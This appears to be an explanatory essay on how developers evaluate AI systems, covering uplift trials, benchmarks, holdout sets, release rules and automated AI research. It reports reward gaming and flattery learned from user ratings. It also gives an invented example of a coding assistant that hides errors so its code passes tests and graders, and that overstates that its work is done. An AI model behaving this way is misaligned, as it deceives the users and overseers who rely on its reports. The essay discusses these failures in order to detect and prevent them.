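METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust conclusion than the slowdown. This matters for how developers interpret later surveys, such as one METR published in May 2026. In that survey, 349 technical workers typically reported that AI had increased the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, but METR warned that there were reasons to doubt the size of these gains.

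### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these estimates alongside the original one:

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new programmers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

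METR believes AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but it regards the new figures as unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI.

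A trial can miss a large saving if participants withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and two that take two hours with AI but 20 without. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 64%. If she withholds the last two, the trial will show no saving.

Random assignment can't remove the bias that arises when programmers choose which tasks to submit, because they choose before the tasks are assigned. Some programmers also failed to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

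AI also changes which tasks people choose. A programmer might use an agent to build a chart that she would never have spent 20 hours making by hand. Counting that as 20 hours saved would exaggerate its value to her, but a trial limited to the tasks she used to do would miss the chart.

### Measuring changes in what a user can do

Time saved today also doesn't show whether a programmer is learning or losing skills. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose evaluating AI systems by how they change what people can do. They define a system's utility as

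$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

Here $C$ is a person's capability, which may combine several measurements, such as the quality of their decisions and how well they retain a skill. Each combination of person, goal and setting has its own value of $U$. The "before" value can be the person's capability before they used the system, or their capability without it at the same later date.

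Suppose a junior programmer could solve 50% of a set of problems before she started using an assistant. Six months later, she solves 80% with it and 40% without it. The assistant now adds 40 percentage points to what she can solve alone, but what she can solve alone has fallen by 10 points.

Even that comparison may understate the loss. If similar programmers without the assistant improved from 50% to 60% over the same six months, using it left her 20 points below where she would otherwise have been. A before-and-after measurement would miss this difference, so developers would need a control group to estimate the assistant's effect.

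Mondal and Bhardwaj examined 28 cases in which AI systems had disappointing results in use, and identified three recurring failures of evaluation:

- Proxy displacement means treating a convenient score as the real goal, such as judging code only by whether it passes tests.
- Temporal collapse means mistaking good performance today for a lasting improvement, such as when students do better work with AI but can't repeat it alone.
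- Distributional concealment means letting a good average hide harm to some groups.

They illustrate the third failure with an imaginary coding assistant called DevAssist, which a company is considering for 5,000 engineers. It passes 89% of its coding tests and helps staff finish tasks 32% faster. But its utility is +0.4 for senior engineers and −0.3 for junior ones. If 70% of the engineers were senior, the average utility would be +0.19, so the company might adopt a tool that harmed the other 30%.

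The 28 cases show that these failures occur, but not how often, because Mondal and Bhardwaj chose them as examples. They have also not tested their framework on a real product. It is also hard to decide which abilities count and how much weight to give each. Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to publish these choices before collecting data, and argue that benchmark designers make similar choices without stating them.

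Some trials are fairly cheap. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total. At METR's original rate, paying programmers for 246 two-hour tasks would cost about $74,000. Trials become much more expensive when the outcome is rare or takes months to appear.

For everyday development, Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest simulated users and cheap proxy measures that developers have checked against results from real people, as medical researchers do with surrogate endpoints. This check is essential because the simulated patients in the medical-advice trial did much better than the real participants. Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that simulations alone can't show a system is ready for use.

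### Results that arrive after the model is obsolete

The most serious objection to trials is that they often report on models that developers have already replaced. Participants in the medical-advice trial used the models between August and October 2024. The researchers released a preprint in April 2025, and the journal article followed in February 2026. The AI Consult trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and a journal accepted the paper in June 2026. Developers can't wait that long to choose between two versions of a model.

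The exact figures go out of date fastest. METR's estimate of a 19% slowdown applies to early-2025 tools, and its later data suggest that newer tools did better. Findings about how people use AI may last longer. Patients will probably still leave out important symptoms, and clinicians will still ignore some alerts. But a better model might ask about the missing symptoms, so developers need to test whether these problems persist. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them will benefit.

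A trial's results may also not hold in other settings. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback, so AI Consult might help more at clinics with lower standards, though it might help less where nobody coaches staff to use it. METR's experienced programmers worked on code they knew well, and a newcomer to the same project might gain much more from AI. Repeating a trial in a few settings would show how much the effect varies.

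Trials can be faster if both groups use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had AI and nobody could withhold a task, which avoided two of the problems in METR's earlier trial. But the pilot covered only one task and didn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

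A clinic could run a similar comparison continuously. Penda can replace GPT-4o in AI Consult without changing the rest of the tool, so it could randomly assign some clinicians to each new model and keep the others on the current one. This might quickly show which model leads to fewer prescribing errors. Treatment failures would still be rare, so Penda would have to combine results from several models over the years to learn whether AI Consult prevents them.

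## Combining several signals in one development process

It is usually better to make daily choices with fast signals, such as automated tests, and to use slow ones, such as controlled trials, to check from time to time whether the fast ones still work. A developer who waited for a controlled trial before every change would make only about one change a year. The occasional trial is still needed because a developer who relied only on automated tests could make hundreds of changes without learning that users were worse off.

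### Six methods compared

In January 2026 Anthropic compared six ways of judging an AI agent. The table rates them on relevance, delay, cost, noise and how easily a model or company can game them. Anthropic did not rate how easily they can be gamed, so the last column is based on cases such as Cursor's training rewards and the thumbs ratings behind GPT-4o's flattery.

| Method | Tracks what people care about? | Delay | Cost | Noise | Easy to game? |
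|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Only if the tasks match real use | Short enough for every change | High to build, low to run | Fairly low | Yes, once a model trains on them |
| Monitoring | Covers real use, but often can't tell good answers from bad | Until after release | Moderate | High | Somewhat |
| A/B tests | Yes, for results the product can record | Days or weeks | Needs many users | Low with enough users | Depends on the metric |
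| User feedback | Often | Until after release | Low | High, since few users respond | Yes, by flattery |
| Reading transcripts | Finds subtle faults | Hours or days | Staff time | Varies by reader | Not easily |
| Human grading studies | Close to expert judgement | Weeks | High | Experts disagree | Partly, by style |

The list omits controlled trials that measure results for people. A/B tests come closest.

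Anthropic recommends running automated tests on every change and A/B tests on significant ones, sorting user feedback constantly, and reading some transcripts every week. It recommends saving human grading studies mainly for calibrating automated graders and judging subjective work. Anthropic compares these methods to slices of Swiss cheese because one can catch problems that another misses.

Combining signals helps only if they miss different faults. Suppose three checks each miss 40% of serious faults. If they miss faults independently, $0.4^3$, or 6.4%, get past all three, but if they all miss the same faults, 40% get through and two of the checks add nothing. A developer who already has a rubric-based grader may therefore learn more from a reader without a rubric than from an expert who uses the same rubric.

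### Turning field failures into tests

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A developer can build them as follows:

1. Go through bug reports and support requests, starting with the failures that affect users most.
2. Reproduce each failure and save the state in which it occurred.
3. Write instructions clear enough that two experts would independently agree on whether an attempt passes.
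4. Write a solution that passes, to prove that the task is possible and the grader works.
5. Add cases in which the desired behaviour would be wrong.
6. Run the old and new versions several times each.

Anthropic learned the importance of the fifth step when it built tests for web search in its chatbot. A model tested only on questions that need a search may search for almost everything, so the team also included questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

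A small set of tasks is enough at first because early changes tend to have large effects. With 30 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two versions is about 10 points. A rise from 40% to 80% is therefore clear, but a rise from 80% to 85% could easily be chance.

Developers have to rerun the old version alongside the new one because some failures are intermittent. If an assistant fails a request one time in five, a user may report one of those failures, but the same version will pass a task based on that report 80% of the time. A developer who tests only the new version could mistake a lucky pass for a repair. Repeated runs also measure consistency. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

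A score on these tasks doesn't estimate how often the product fails, because the developer chose tasks on which it had already failed. The tasks also can't include faults that nobody noticed.

### Checking a fast score against a slow outcome

A developer can use past releases to check whether benchmark gains led to better results for users. For example, a company could record the share of its coding assistant's edits that remain in users' code after 30 days.

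| Release | Benchmark score | Edits kept | Change in score | Change in edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 70% | | |
| 2 | 60% | 71% | +8 | +1 |
| 3 | 63% | 73% | +3 | +2 |
| 4 | 70% | 72% | +7 | −1 |
| 5 | 72% | 74% | +2 | +2 |
| 6 | 78% | 76% | +6 | +2 |

The correlation between the score and the share of edits kept is 0.91, but both rose over the same months, and many unrelated quantities would have risen too. The company wants to know whether a larger gain in the score brings a larger gain for users, so it should compare the changes in the two measures, which have a correlation of −0.61.

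Five changes are far too few to conclude that the benchmark is harmful. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.97 to +0.59, so the benchmark may also be a reasonably good guide. The company would need about 16 changes to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from chance. With monthly releases, that would take well over a year, and its users and their tasks would change in the meantime.

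The record is also biased. The company released only versions that scored well, so it has no data on versions that scored badly but that users might have preferred. Occasionally giving a lower-scoring version to 1% of users, provided it is safe, would fill this gap and supply more data points.

### Keeping some signals out of training

Once a developer trains on a signal, that signal is no longer an independent check on the result. Field failures are useful for both training and checking, so the developer has to divide them. It should first group them by cause, because otherwise one report of a bug could be used for training and another report of the same bug for checking. It can then train on half of the groups and hold back the other half for checking.

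Choosing between versions by their scores on a withheld set also makes the set less reliable, though more slowly than training on it does, because the winner's score is partly luck. A team can avoid this by using the set to test only the version it intends to release. If engineers then study a failed case from the withheld set to fix the problem, they should move that case to the training set and find a replacement.

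Scoring new tasks with the same grader repeats that grader's mistakes, so at least one check should use a different method. For example, a company that rewards its model for accepted edits might ask maintainers to review some of those edits a month later.

The model can't learn from failures that the developer withholds from training to use as a check. When a fault is rare and dangerous, the developer may prefer to train on every known example and write new variations for the check.

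### Deciding in advance which signal prevails

Shortly before launching the GPT-4o update, OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts against good A/B test results. A developer can set rules for resolving such conflicts before testing starts, when nobody knows which rule would favour a launch.

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends two types of threshold. Some failures are unacceptable however well the system does overall, and the developer must fix them and test again. For everything else, the developer can compare the system with its previous version, people doing the same work, or similar products.

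These thresholds still leave conflicts between ordinary signals. A reasonable default is to prioritize the signal closest to the outcome people want, provided it is precise enough. Twelve experts who slightly prefer the old version shouldn't overrule 5,000 tests. The rules can therefore specify the largest acceptable decline and how certain the developer must be that the true decline is smaller. They can also require a follow-up when a tester has a vague objection, such as a targeted test within three days.

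Giving every signal a veto would block too many good versions. If eight independent checks each wrongly reject 5% of good versions, about 34% of good versions will fail at least one. Vetoes are best kept for serious harms and for one or two measures close to the product's purpose.

### CIRCLE

These techniques assume that the developer already knows which outcomes matter. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) proposes a six-stage process that begins by asking the people affected. The paper illustrates the process with a school considering a chatbot.

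| Stage | What happens at the school | Resulting document |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | School leaders, teachers and the community say they fear over-reliance on the chatbot | Context brief |
| Identify | Evaluators define over-reliance in terms of behaviour and choose methods | Evaluation design plan |
| Represent | Teachers with varied experience try the chatbot | Evaluation execution plan |
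| Compare | Evaluators examine how often teachers check AI-written quizzes, along with transcripts and quiz results | Findings report |
| Learn | Teachers and evaluators discuss what the results mean for the school | Insights brief |
| Extend | The school monitors use and learning, then revises its questions | Monitoring plan |

Each document feeds into the next stage, so a reader can trace any number in the findings to a concern someone raised. Automated tests run alongside the trials and use the same definitions, which allows the two to be compared. A developer starting from an existing benchmark might have measured the quizzes' accuracy without checking whether teachers still read them.

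Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that CIRCLE is slower and more expensive than a benchmark, and that many teams may be unable to sustain it alone. The school example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show that CIRCLE leads to better decisions. A developer with monthly releases could not repeat all six stages for each release, but it could use the early stages once a year to review what it measures.

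### One release from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to replace version 7 of its coding assistant with version 8. It writes down these rules before testing:

- If the assistant deletes a user's files without permission, the release stops.
- Among patches that pass the tests, blind reviewers' acceptance rate may not fall by more than 10 points, and the 95% confidence interval must exclude a larger fall.
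- The share of edits that users keep for 14 days takes priority over their ratings.
- The benchmark helps choose candidates but can't override the other rules.

All the results below are invented.

| Day | Signal | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benchmark of 500 tasks | 64% | 71% |
| 2 | Automated grader's score for code quality | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 4 | Transcripts in which the assistant hides an error, out of 60 | 1 | 9 |
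| 9 | Passing patches that blind reviewers accept, out of 150 | 61% | 49% |

No files disappear during testing, but on day 3, staff who try the new version say it is too confident that its work is finished. Others then read transcripts and find that version 8 often writes code that ignores errors and keeps running. This code passes the tests, and the grader gives it credit because the rubric has a criterion for handling errors. The reviewers reject it because a program that hides its errors is hard to repair.

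The acceptance rate has fallen by 12 points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 23, so the second rule blocks the release. The company can also multiply the benchmark score by the acceptance rate to estimate the share of tasks on which the assistant produces acceptable work. This estimate fell from 39% to 35% while the benchmark score rose by seven points.

The team rewrites the faulty criterion and builds 40 tasks from the hidden errors. It trains on 20 of them and withholds the other 20. Version 8 passes 5 of the withheld tasks, and the retrained version 8.1 passes 17. Version 8.1 scores 69% on the benchmark, two points below version 8. In a new blind review, maintainers accept 66% of its passing patches and again accept 61% of version 7's. The interval for this difference runs from −6 to +16 points, which satisfies the rule. The estimated share of acceptable work is now 46%.

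On day 25 the company starts an A/B test with a small share of its users. Three weeks later, users of version 8.1 have kept 74.9% of its edits, compared with 74.0% for version 7, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.2 to 1.6 points. But approval has dropped from 81% to 78%. Staff read 100 of the sessions that users rated badly and find that many users disliked being told that a task had failed. Under the third rule, the share of edits kept takes priority over approval, so the company expands the release.

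When version 8.1 has reached 20% of users, monitoring shows that it crashes three times as often as version 7 on one operating system. Engineers pause the expansion, fix the fault and add four tests. They release the version to all users on day 55.

The company also runs a yearly trial that measures how long programmers take to finish their work. Version 8.1 will be obsolete when the results arrive, but they can show whether assistants with a higher share of kept edits also save more time, and so whether the third rule makes sense.

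### When checks take longer than releases

A competitor that releases every month would have launched a new version before day 55. Anthropic says that teams with good automated tests can adopt a new model within days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. The company could have saved time by running the expert review and the A/B test together, but some users would then have received version 8 with its hidden errors.

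A slow check can instead support several releases if it validates a measure rather than a single version of the system. If a trial shows that the number of edits users keep correlates with the time they save, the company can rely on kept edits for a while. It should schedule the next trial according to how much it has optimised the measure, because a week of intensive training against it could invalidate the earlier result, while a year of light use may have little effect.

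### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Only the company can see most of the evidence in this example. Customers might learn the benchmark score, but they would have to take the reviewers' verdicts and the A/B results on trust.

Outside evaluators with special access face a similar problem when they publish. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions, but readers can't check how well the missing evidence supports those conclusions.

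The main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The redacted evidence could matter a great deal because the range is so wide.

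*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said companies should minimise "the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. This would let more people check the company's claims, but the public would still depend on what those evaluators are allowed to publish. A company could reveal more, without exposing users' data or its methods, by publishing its release rules in advance and then reporting which ones a version failed.

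### Automated research and goals a machine can score

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, and this may influence which improvements developers pursue. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI did.

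The estimate depends on Claude's ratings of its own role, and the total doesn't show which work people delegate. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) provides some evidence on that by sorting the text that coding agents produced for OpenAI researchers by type of work. Code was the largest category in January 2026. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. This measure understates planning somewhat, because a decision that directs a month of work may take only a paragraph.

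Agents do best when someone has already defined the goal and how to score it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude has to speed up a model-training program, which must still pass correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

In another experiment, Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its supervisor. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's results and those of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer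 cleanly to full-scale models, which is a risk when agents optimize heavily for a score on small models.

Agents did much worse when they had to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 for each. The agents did all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. Every draft had also failed the agents' own automated reviews, but the agents added caveats and kept to the same unpromising approach.

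Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own methods. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and more capable models have appeared since. There are also signs that AI judgement is improving. Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments when its researchers had followed an unhelpful direction and asked models what to do next. Another Claude model judged that Anthropic's best model made a better choice than the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026.

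If agents make it much easier to improve anything with an automatic score, the economics of divided effort predicts that developers will put more effort into such goals and less into others. But OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time, and choosing goals may be one of them, which would push in the opposite direction. Neither company's figures record which goals the delegated work served, so they can't show which effect is stronger. A developer could find out by recording how many of its changes were supported only by an automated score.

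Human checking also has to keep up with the amount of work. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If reviewers can read only as much as before, the share of code they read falls to an eighth of what it was. AI reviewers can help, though Anthropic found that one would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

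### The case for better benchmarks

Given these difficulties, a developer might reasonably spend most of its effort on improving its benchmarks. Field failures and experts' complaints are most useful when turned into tests, because the developer can run these on every later version. Better tests can also correct a mistaken impression of a model. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests allowed only one attempt and missed gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built tests for agents, which measured the model's progress much more clearly.

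Human judgement is also less reliable than it may seem. Kirgis and colleagues note that in 2014 and 2021 a leading AI conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. When there are several noisy signals, a manager who wants to launch can usually find one that supports the launch, which is harder to do with a fixed test.

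These reasons support keeping automated tests at the centre, as Anthropic does, but they give less support for dropping the other signals, because someone has to notice what the current tests miss before the tests can be improved. In the invented release, version 8 came out ahead on both the benchmark and the grader, and the team found the hidden errors only by trying the assistant and reading its transcripts.

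The right balance of signals depends on the product. If the goal is to make a program run faster without changing its output, a timer and thorough correctness tests cover almost everything. A tutoring system can produce accurate answers while its students learn less, so its developer needs evidence from students.

How affordable this process is also depends on the developer's size. The two rounds of blind review in the example involved 600 patches. Reviewing them at $86 each, the cost of a first review in GDPval, would come to about $52,000. That is 2% of what it cost to train the large Olmo 3 reasoning model, but it could be more than a small company spends on adapting someone else's model. Such a company could start with a few dozen tests based on real failures and spend an hour a week reading transcripts.
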